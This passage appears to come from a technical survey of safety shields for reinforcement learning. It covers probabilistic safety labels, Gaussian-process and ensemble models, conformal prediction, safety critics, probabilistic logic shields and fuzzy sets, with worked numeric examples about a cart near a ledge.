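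The Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The point estimate did worst in a task where the agent has to walk around a predator, and the agent hardly left the starting area. A likely reason is the prior, which makes every untried step look dangerous. Allowing random actions outside the shield made no significant difference on some tasks, but on two tasks the agent missed better routes without them.

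No interval between shield updates was best on both tasks. On the aircraft task, the violation probability was 12.9% with updates every 250 episodes and 7.0% with updates every 2,000. On a task near a gravity well, it was 0.0% with frequent updates and 8.2% with rare ones, but the frequently updated shield kept the agent from earning much reward. Each update can also lower performance for a while, because the agent has learned to act under the previous shield.

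For a real machine, this suggests starting with a cautious label and gathering the missing data deliberately, either in a simulator or under supervision with a net below the ledge. Random exploration eventually gathers the same data, but without control over when or where.

### Counts from language-model agents

The same counting works for agents whose actions come from a large language model, a program trained on text. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, applies it to simulated household robots and self-driving cars. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another.

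The result is a Markov chain, an MDP without a choice of actions, because the transition probabilities already reflect the agent's usual behaviour. Each label therefore belongs to a state instead of a state-action pair, and gives the probability of staying safe if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. When this probability drops below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

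For the household tasks, the system adds one imaginary observation to every physically possible transition. For the cart's ledge, this would give the same 9.1% and 5.4% as the uniform prior. The results below are for a language model choosing the robot's actions.

| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
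| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning allowed more unsafe runs but preserved about 80% of the completed tasks, so it is the better choice where an occasional violation is tolerable.

In the driving simulator, the monitor warned before every violation, by up to 15.8 seconds when it required only a 0.3 probability of staying safe. At that setting it raised no false alarms on a set of safe drives from six kinds of scenario. It raised false alarms on 75% of these drives at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7. The monitor probably overstates the danger, since to avoid false alarms it had to wait until its estimated probability of a violation exceeded 70%. One possible reason is that the model learned from scenarios designed to provoke violations.

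Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs for each task or scenario. To estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, they would have needed 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks under a stricter guarantee. The labels they tested are therefore point estimates with no such guarantee, and the evidence that the monitor is useful comes from experiments on these tasks.

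Counting more runs would not correct a poor choice of which facts to record. If the model records only whether a car is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, a car at 1 metre per second and a car at 20 are in the same state and get the same label.

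## Labels for continuous systems with learned models

A finer grid would separate the car at 1 metre per second from the car at 20, but the table would become too large to fill. A simulated hopping robot used in several experiments has 11 numbers for its state and three for its action. With ten values for each number, the table would have 10¹⁴ state-action pairs. Counting also treats neighbouring cells as unrelated, so 200 safe passes at 1.0 metres per second give no information about a pass at 1.1 metres per second.

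When positions, speeds and steering angles are real numbers, an engineer can calculate the label at run time for each action the controller proposes, using learned dynamics (a model of how the system responds to actions, estimated from data). Alternatively, the engineer can train a function that returns a label for any state-action pair. Either way, most labels are for pairs that nobody has tried, so they depend on an estimate of how wrong the model could be for those pairs.

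### One predicted step

A Gaussian process is a common choice of model when data are scarce. For any input it gives a mean and a variance:

- mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
- variance = α² − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here y lists the measured outcomes and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in them. K contains the similarity between each pair of measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k contains the similarity between the new input and each measured one. The usual similarity function is α² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and α is the uncertainty before any measurement.

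Suppose the cart drove beside a wall at 1 metre per second and drifted 10 cm towards it in one step. With this single measurement, α = 10 cm, σ = 6 cm and ℓ = 0.6 metres per second, the formulas give:

| Speed (m/s) | Predicted drift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.4 cm | 5.1 cm |
| 1.5 | 5.2 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 3.0 | 0.0 cm | 10.0 cm |

Far from the measurement, the prediction returns to the initial guess of no drift, with the full initial uncertainty.

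Now suppose the cart is 30 cm from the wall and the controller proposes 1.5 metres per second. The predicted distance after the step is about 25 cm. The standard deviation is 8 cm for the model uncertainty and 6 cm for the outcome noise. Their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 cm. The wall is 2.5 standard deviations away, and a normal distribution has 0.6% of its probability beyond that point, so the label is a 0.6% chance of contact.

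More measurements at this speed would shrink the 8 cm standard deviation but not the 6 cm one. If the prediction stayed at 25 cm, the label would fall from 0.6% toward 0.002%. The two standard deviations are worth storing separately, because the 0.6% label doesn't show that most of the risk comes from a lack of data.

The error band is valid only if the true drift changes as smoothly as the similarity function assumes. If the tyres suddenly lose grip at 1.2 metres per second, a curve fitted to measurements at 1.1 and 1.3 will miss the jump in drift, yet the error band between those points will still be narrow.

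### How the band widens

If the controller keeps the predicted distance at 25 cm for four steps without correcting for the cart's actual position, the band widens at every step. How fast it widens depends on whether the model's errors are independent from step to step or the same each time.

| Step | Standard deviation, independent errors | Chance of contact | Standard deviation, repeated model error | Chance of contact |
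|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 cm | 0.6% | 10.0 cm | 0.6% |
| 2 | 14.1 cm | 3.9% | 18.1 cm | 8.4% |
| 3 | 17.3 cm | 7.4% | 26.2 cm | 17.0% |
| 4 | 20.0 cm | 10.6% | 34.2 cm | 23.2% |

Independent errors partly cancel out, but a repeated error doesn't. Repetition is the more realistic assumption here because a model that underestimates the drift at 1.5 metres per second will do so at every step at that speed.

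Steering corrections keep the band narrow. If errors are independent and the cart measures its position and corrects half of any deviation at each step, the standard deviation levels off at 11.5 cm and the chance of contact at any one step stays near 1.5%. The label for a proposed action in a continuous system therefore depends heavily on which controller takes over afterward.

### Checking for a way back

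Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a shield they called the predictive safety filter, which extends their earlier method for linear systems. At every step, the controller requests an action, and the filter looks for the closest action after which it can still plan a route to a known safe region. If the requested action itself allows such a route, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the filter finds no new plan, the system follows the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to the safe region.

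Because the model is uncertain, the plan must keep a margin from every limit, and the margin grows with each step ahead:

margin after i steps = ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

ε is the margin for the first step, as a fraction of the limit. ρ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well steering can correct a deviation, with lower values for better correction. The margin levels off for the same reason as the cart's 11.5 cm.

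The paper's example is a simulated pendulum that has to swing from hanging down (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. Wabersich and Zeilinger set ε to 0.02 and ρ to 0.99, so the plan has to stay below 181.3° one step ahead and below about 149° ten steps ahead. The safe region is near the bottom, where the pendulum hangs almost still, so the filter lets it approach the top only if it could swing back down within 20 steps. The filter also avoids plans through regions where the model's predictions are too uncertain. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of data, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

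The theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough for the margin. It doesn't give numerical values, so the team found them by simulation.

### The recovery-based shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the search for a plan with a fixed backup controller. The shield needs this controller in advance, and a region in which the controller can keep the system indefinitely despite any disturbance. For the cart, the controller could brake, and the region could be all states in which the cart is nearly stationary and away from the wall.

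The shield checks each proposed action in four steps.

1. It predicts the next state with the Gaussian processes.
2. It predicts up to N further steps under the backup controller and draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to represent the uncertainty.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and that the last one lies entirely inside the known region.
4. If so, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

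The result is a yes-or-no label based on a probability. The operator chooses how much risk to tolerate per step, and the tolerances add up over the run. At 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%. Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids the roughly 46,000 simulated runs per check that the shield would need to confirm a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence by sampling.

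Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, the shielded system had a measured safety probability of 1 on all ten. On seven, it also earned the highest reward among the equally safe methods. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on one obstacle course (34.2 against 22.9) but hit the obstacle every time. The shielded system also had accidents early in training, because the Gaussian processes didn't yet have enough data. At the end of training, the learned controller was still unsafe without the shield.

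On the hopping robot, the shield overrode the controller at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the backup controller chose every action. The known region was too small for hopping, and Goodall describes finding larger ones for such robots as an open problem. Finding such a region also requires a model. The team derived the backup controller from the simulator's dynamics, which somebody with a real robot and no model couldn't do.

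The guarantee has weak points besides the smoothness assumption. The formula for the ellipsoids has no term for a model error that repeats from step to step, so it corresponds to the narrower band in the cart's table. To account for such errors, the theorem assumes that the true error stays within a fixed multiple of the predicted spread. It also assumes that the predictions are close to normally distributed. In Goodall's tests on the obstacle tasks, they were slightly non-normal from the twelfth step on.

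The ellipsoids may also be too small. For a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a radius of 4.26 standard deviations, which is correct for a single quantity. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with this radius leaves out about 0.11% of a normal distribution, roughly 100 times the tolerance. The stated bound is therefore probably too optimistic for tasks with four state variables, although the error is smaller where each limit concerns only one variable.

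### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with many variables. Goodall names about 20 as the point where the computation gets demanding. The usual alternative is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formulas for M networks f₁ to f_M:

- prediction: μ(s, a) = (1/M) × the sum of all fₘ(s, a)
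- disagreement: u(s, a) = (1/M) × the sum of all ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

If five networks predict that the cart will be 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 cm from the wall, the mean is 25 cm and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 100 cm², a standard deviation of 10 cm. If they predict 24, 25, 25, 25 and 26 cm, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.6 cm. Disagreement measures model uncertainty. Each network can also predict a variance along with its mean to include outcome randomness, as *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) explains.

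The second group of predictions could still be wrong. If every training run took place on a dry floor, all five networks may predict about 25 cm on a wet one, where the cart will hit the wall. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that networks with very similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks that process graph-structured data. Separately trained members converged to nearly the same predictions and kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. Networks that are too small for the task can also agree on a poor approximation. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that agreement indicates a reliable model only if the model has enough capacity.

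*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the correlation between disagreement and error. It was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy like the one behind the training data, but only 0.027 when the actions were random, so disagreement gave almost no warning in the situations where a shield needs it most. Training makes this worse because a policy that maximises predicted reward tends to find actions whose reward the model overestimates. If all the networks share that error, their disagreement won't reveal it.

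### Staying where the model is accurate

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses disagreement to decide where the system may go. It needs no backup controller or known safe region, only a definition of failure and some initial data from the engineer.

An ensemble of seven networks learns the dynamics. A state-action pair counts as well predicted if the uncertainty due to the networks' disagreement is below a threshold. A second learning program then trains the filter entirely in simulation, using the learned model. The program earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and well predicted. If the system fails or leaves the well-predicted area, the program loses 100 points and the run ends. The filter divides the possible actions into an allowed and a forbidden side, and replaces a forbidden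 action with the nearest allowed one. The controller then collects new data with the filter active, and the cycle repeats with a better model. As the well-predicted area grows, the filter becomes less strict.

The penalty is the same for a crash and an unfamiliar state, so the filter treats "unknown" as "unsafe", as SABRE does. To find out why it blocked an action, someone has to look up the disagreement separately.

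Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and at most one per run on the cart. Among the safe methods, it earned the most reward on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. A model-based method without a filter earned more on both.

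The failure counts exclude the initial data, which the team collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 interactions and the walker 4 million. At 50 actions a second, 4 million interactions would take a real robot 22 hours without protection. An existing log could replace this data, but few operators have a suitable one. Every other action in the team's dataset was random, to cover the range of possible actions.

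No theorem guarantees that predictions are accurate in the area classed as well predicted. Eisele and colleagues checked their accuracy on the cart by comparing predicted and true next states on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every state-action pair that the ensemble classed as well predicted had an error below 0.01, and many pairs outside the area were accurate too, which suggests that the threshold was cautious for the cart. The team reports no such check for the walker, where errors shared across the ensemble would be harder to find.

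### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the model with a test on fresh data. The engineer records the prediction errors in n calibration runs, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 18 cm, the true distance in the next run will be within 18 cm of the prediction with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 95%. A predicted distance of 25 cm then leaves 7 cm to spare, so the shield allows the action. The method works with any predictor, but a worse one has larger errors and therefore gets a wider margin.

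The 95% is an average over all runs. If 90% of runs are in dry weather and 10% in rain, the margin could hold in 99% of the dry runs and only 60% of the wet ones, which still averages about 95%. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a particular state-action pair, although a label attached to one may make it look as if it does.

It also requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. A learning controller breaks this condition, because each update to the policy changes the states the machine visits. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) corrects for this by widening the margin after each update:

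new margin = old margin + β × (largest change in the policy)

Suppose the updated policy changes the cart's speed by at most 0.2 metres per second, and each change of 0.1 metres per second can add 2 cm to the prediction error. The margin then grows from 18 to 22 cm until the operator has collected new calibration runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes the same approach. This approach requires knowing β, which describes how strongly a change in the policy can affect the errors. That is a smoothness assumption, like the one Gaussian processes need.

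Even adding the margin for the first time can invalidate it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a robot among other agents that react to it. The engineer calibrates the margin using a controller without one, then adds it. The robot now keeps more distance, the other agents respond differently, and the calibration data no longer match their behavior. The paper therefore looks for a margin that remains correct after the robot and the other agents have adjusted to it. The surroundings can also change independently of the robot, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and visibility among the causes.

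*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy can depart from one known to be safe, instead of correcting for the change afterwards. It uses calibration data to decide how much more likely the new policy may make any action. This avoids estimating how the data have shifted, which is difficult with many variables. The method controls risk only in expectation, so a 10% limit would allow a procedure that produces a perfectly safe policy nine times out of ten and one certain to cause an accident the tenth time. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the policy in use is probably safe, but this guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the amount of data grows.

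### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that predicts future violations from a state-action pair. It is fast because it needs no step-by-step simulation at run time.

*Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) describes an early, related method that labels states instead of state-action pairs. From simulations of a quadcopter, the method learns to compress the quadcopter's state into a few numbers and to estimate from them the probability that it can still recover. When the probability drops to a threshold, a corrective controller takes over. Part of the uncertainty comes from the compression, because a recoverable state and an unrecoverable one can be reduced to the same numbers. The two states then get the same label, and more data won't separate them.

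Dyna-SAuR also trains a critic, but its output isn't a probability. With the reward of 1 per safe step and the penalty of 100, a critic value of 90 means the system will last at least 298 steps on average before it fails or leaves the well-predicted area. Individual runs can still fail much earlier than the average, so a value of 90 doesn't rule out a considerable risk in the next few steps.

*ProSh*, first posted in October 2025, combines a critic with a risk budget. The critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each state-action pair, replacing the exact floors that budget shields compute from a known model. If a proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the mixture fits the budget.

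The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy:

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

Δ is the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs, and γ is the discount factor, which makes costs count less the further ahead they lie. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. For a budget of 10, which the team used in four of its six tasks, the guaranteed limit would be 20. Nobody can measure Δ in a continuous system, because there are infinitely many pairs and the largest error may be where the agent has never been.

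The limit also applies to expected cost rather than the probability of a violation, so a few severe accidents can count the same as many slight ones, as with expected damage.

*ProSh* also proves that, with an accurate critic, the shield admits a policy whose reward is practically as high as that of the best policy within the limit. This proof covers only deterministic environments, in which an action always leads to the same next state, because after a random event the method gives each possible next state its own floor plus the same surplus. At the two gates from the impossibility proof, the cart would therefore arrive with a budget of 0.5 whichever gate it reached, and could take either bridge only half the time. It could not follow a plan that uses the whole allowance on the east bridge, although a shield with separately declared budgets accepts that plan.

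The experiments compared the method with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. On the two tasks with speed limits and the two that involved driving in circles inside a boundary, the method's cost stayed below the limit throughout training or after a few steps. On the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost stayed within the limit of 5, but the variation between runs extended above it. Only PPO-Saute, which includes the remaining safety allowance in the state, was safe on all six tasks, but it earned almost no reward on the two goal tasks. Three training runs per task are too few to show how often the critic is badly wrong, so anyone using one should compare its predictions with actual costs.

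## Safety rules whose facts carry probabilities

A person can write the rule that driving into an obstacle is a crash without any data, and the rule also holds in places the machine has never visited. Whether the rule applies is uncertain, because a camera system may classify a shadow as an obstacle or miss a real one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) combines hand-written rules with a probability for each fact.

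The shield is a short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities. A person writes the rules, and a neural network estimates the probability of each fact, such as "obstacle in front", from sensor data. The controller supplies its probability of choosing each action. The program then returns the probability that each action is safe. It needs only the facts and dynamics that matter for safety, not a model of the whole environment.

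### One rule with two uncertain facts

Suppose the cart's operator writes the rule "the cart falls if it takes the ledge while the ledge is wet and the wind is strong". The network gives a probability of 0.3 for a wet ledge and 0.2 for a strong wind. Each of these two conditions can be true or false, so there are four possible combinations.

| Wet ledge | Strong wind | Probability | Fall on the ledge |
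|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | No |
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | No |

The cart falls only in the first case, so the ledge is 94% safe.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that a wet ledge makes a strong wind neither more nor less likely. KU Leuven's *Tossing coins*, a ProbLog tutorial, does the same calculation for two coins, where the assumption is reasonable, but it often isn't for weather. If strong winds always bring rain, both facts are true with probability 0.2, and the ledge is only 80% safe. A shield with a 10% risk threshold would then block the ledge, although it would allow it if the facts were independent.

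The operator can correct this by adding a fact "storm", with probability 0.2, and rules that make a storm cause both rain and wind. Another fact, "drizzle", with probability 0.125, accounts for the remaining rain (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, therefore call independence a modelling choice. But van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, point out that programs in practice usually lack such facts. They give the example of self-driving cars with a partly blocked view, where independent facts can't represent the true probabilities.

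### Reweighting the actions

The shield doesn't forbid actions. It multiplies the probability of each action by its probability of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a = old probability of a × P(safe | a) / (sum, over all actions b, of old probability of b × P(safe | b))

The denominator is the average safety of the old policy. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), a plain-language account by Yang, works through an example with a car. The network gives an 80% chance of an obstacle in front, 20% on the left and 50% on the right. The rules are also probabilistic, with accelerating towards an obstacle causing a crash 90% of the time and turning towards one causing a crash 40% of the time.

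| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The chance of a crash falls from 40.8% to 23.7%. The 28% chance that accelerating is safe reflects uncertainty about whether there is an obstacle and about what happens if there is one. Accelerating is completely safe if there is no obstacle, but only 10% safe if there is. A better camera would show whether there is an obstacle, but it wouldn't change the rule's 90% chance that accelerating is unsafe when there is one.

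The effect on the cart is much smaller. A policy that takes the first ledge 80% of the time has an average safety of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96. The new probability of taking the ledge is 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.96 = 79.2%, and the chance of a fall there drops from 4.0% to 3.96%.

### What the proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the reweighted policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. The new average safety is the average squared safety value, divided by the old average. The increase is the variance of the safety values divided by the old average, which can't be negative. Reweighting therefore does little when the controller's likely actions are about equally safe.

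The theorem puts no cap on risk. A controller that always takes the ledge still always takes it after reweighting, even if the ledge is only 1% safe, because no other action has any probability to scale up. If the cart's controller takes each ledge 80% of the time, reweighting at both crossings lowers the risk of a run from 11.7% to 11.5%, still above the operator's 10% limit. *ProSh* also changes action probabilities, but it enforces a risk budget. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the logic shield to several interacting agents and states that the shield doesn't guarantee safety at each step, only an improvement in expectation.

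Like other shield guarantees, this one holds only within the model. If the network overlooks an obstacle or the rules omit a hazard, the reweighted policy may be more dangerous than the original.

### Training through the rules

ProbLog can compile the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each input would change the probability of being safe. The controller's network can then be trained to increase that probability.

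In Yang and colleagues' method, the controller both acts on the reweighted probabilities and learns from them, which avoids the distortion that a post-shield can cause during training. Training also adds a penalty of −ln(average safety), which is 0 for a completely safe policy and 0.27 for the car after reweighting. Because the program rates every available action, the controller can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it.

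Differentiable rules are convenient for training a network but not essential. Marra and colleagues describe several ways to train with rules that aren't differentiable. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, block some actions outright and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which also gives a valid training signal.

### The 2023 experiments

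Yang and colleagues tested the method on a grid with stationary fires (Stars), a version of Pac-Man and a car-racing game, each in an easier and a harder configuration. They trained every controller for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The facts came from networks that were more than 99% accurate. They compared the method with a yes-or-no shield that used the same rules and sensors but rounded each sensor reading to 0 or 1. The table shows violations during training, scaled from 0 to 1 for each task.

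| Task | No shield | Yes-or-no shield | Logic shield with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The logic shield had the fewest violations on every task except the easier version of Stars, and it earned a slightly higher average reward than the other two. On the smoother racing track, the yes-or-no shield did worse than no shield. Better sensors didn't help, because the rules covered only where the grass was, not the car's momentum.

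Reweighting accounts for only part of the gain. Averaged over the six tasks, violations were 0.55 with the yes-or-no shield, 0.49 with reweighting alone, 0.55 with the penalty alone and 0.33 with both. The team didn't test a yes-or-no shield combined with the penalty, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from using probabilities. They also chose the penalty's weight separately for each task to minimise violations. On the curlier track, a weight ten times higher raised violations from 0.17 to 0.77.

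### Labels for several steps

In these programs, a label covers only one or two steps, so it misses later dangers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light and is then too close to stop when it turns red.

A program can look further ahead, but the computation required rises steeply. In Yang and colleagues' Pac-Man game, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and looking three steps ahead reduced them to 0.57. With four steps, the program needed 40 sensors instead of 4, the circuit was over 3,000 times larger than for one step, and evaluating it took 27 seconds.

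In November 2026, Ascari and colleagues moved the label from single actions to options. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive to the next crossing", with its own rule for when to stop. Its label is the probability that every step is safe:

safety(s, o) = the average of P(safe | s, a) × [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × safety(s′, o)]

Here a is the action that option o takes in state s, s′ is the next state, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If the option continues, the formula multiplies the safety of the present step by the safety of the remaining steps. The method needs no model of the environment because a critic learns these values from experience. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for the old state towards the right-hand side of the formula, which it calculates using its current estimate for the new state.

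The one-way alley ends in a ledge with a 20% chance of a fall. The one-step label at its entrance is 100% safe, but an option that drives through the whole alley is 80% safe. If the controller would otherwise choose this option half the time and a riskless road the other half, reweighting by the safety labels lowers the option's probability to 0.4 / 0.9 = 44%. But if the option ended just before the ledge, its label would be 100%.

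The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The vehicle had four options, each of which drove it to the next intersection in one direction. In half the episodes, pedestrians occupied the shortest route. A large map also had a forbidden zone. On a smaller map, the vehicle had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it couldn't always brake or turn in time. Each method ran for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

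On the large map, the controller with the option shield learned to reach the goal with 87% fewer violations than the same controller without a shield. With a pretrained critic, violations were close to zero. The controller with the one-step logic shield also had few violations there, but it never learned to reach the goal. On the smaller map, where both controllers learned the task, the option shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield, or 98% fewer with the pretrained critic. Some of this advantage may come from the ready-made options, since they also make the route easier to learn. The 75% figure is more relevant for a machine without a simulator, because in that case the critic learned from the same runs as the policy.

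The team assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. With noisy sensors, multiplying the safety probabilities of successive steps can count the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next five cells all belong to a forbidden zone and a 90% chance that none do. Driving through all five has a 90% chance of being safe, but multiplying their separate labels gives 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

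### Where the facts come from

Yang and colleagues trained their sensor networks beforehand on images whose contents they knew. For a real robot, labelling every fact in every image takes a lot of work. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the network using only labels for whether a scene obeys a rule, such as one against holding scissors close to a person. On photographs of a real robot, the system judged 92% of scenes correctly across seven tasks. The better of two general vision-language models reached 55%, even with the rules in its instructions. The system still misses violations that no rule covers, and it has no information about objects that its detector overlooks.

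A network can reach correct verdicts without having learned the right facts. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. If someone then reuses it in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights, the vehicle won't stop for pedestrians. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network 20 times to tell whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, were different. It learned the task every time, but in 11 of the 20 runs it read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. An auditor should therefore check the facts against labelled images as well as the final verdicts.

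### An action that is 60% safe

Suppose a controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one of them has a 60% probability of being safe. The table shows how often the controller takes that action under reweighting and under a shield that blocks any action with a risk above 10%. If no action passes, this shield allows only the safest ones.

| Safety of the other action | Reweighting | Blocking |
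|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 100% |

In the first row, reweighting leaves a 15% chance of an accident that blocking avoids. In the last row, it still sometimes chooses the action with only a 20% chance of being safe. Reweighting blocks an action only if its probability of being safe is 0.

Blocking gives these results only if the shield applies its threshold to the final probability. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being safe because there is a 40% chance that a person is in the way. The yes-or-no shield in the 2023 experiments would round the 40% down to "no person" and allow the action without restriction. Han and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because it blocks actions based on only the most likely description of the scene. For a serious hazard, it is safer to keep the probabilities until the last step and then apply a strict threshold.

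Han and colleagues compared their blocking method with Yang and colleagues' logic shield on 16 puzzle tasks, including Sudoku and placing queens on a chessboard. Violations occurred in 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes with blocking and in 5.9% to 98.2% with the logic shield. The two methods interpret the state differently, so blocking may not explain all of the difference. These puzzles suit blocking because each move is either legal or illegal. When every action carries some risk, reweighting can still favour the safer ones. An engineer can also combine the two by blocking actions above the threshold and reweighting the rest.

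## Fuzzy control and degrees of safety

In a logic shield, a value of 0.3 for "wet ledge" is the probability that the ledge is wet. The program treats the ledge as either wet or dry, and the sensors leave some doubt about which. A fuzzy degree instead describes an in-between state, such as a slightly damp ledge or a cart rather near the edge, which can exist even when every sensor works perfectly. Engineers have built controllers that use fuzzy degrees since the 1970s, and researchers were combining them with reinforcement learning by the early 1990s.

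### Fuzzy sets

An ordinary set either contains an object or doesn't. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) proposed sets that allow partial membership, for classes such as "tall men" that have no sharp boundary. A membership function gives each object a degree from 0 (not a member) to 1 (full member). For "numbers much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. These values are precise but subjective.

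The cart's operator might give "near the edge" a degree of 1 up to a distance of 10 cm and 0 from 60 cm, with a straight line in between:

near = (60 − distance in cm) / 50

When the cart is 25 cm from the edge, it is "near the edge" to degree 0.7. The degree of "wet floor" could rise linearly from 0 on a dry floor to 1 under 1 mm of water, so half a millimetre gives 0.5.

Zadeh also defined "not", "and" and "or" for degrees:

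- not A = 1 − A
- A and B = the smaller of the two degrees
- A or B = the larger of the two degrees

The cart is therefore "not near" to degree 0.3, "near and wet" to degree 0.5, and "near or wet" to degree 0.7. If every degree is 0 or 1, the three rules give the same results as ordinary logic.

Two cut-offs turn a degree into one of three labels. With cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2, the cart counts as near up to 20 cm, as not near from 50 cm, and as borderline in between. Borderline is different from the "unknown" label that some shields use. A finer check or more data may settle whether an unknown action is safe, but a cart at 35 cm remains a borderline case of "near" no matter how precisely we measure the distance.

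### From degrees to a single output

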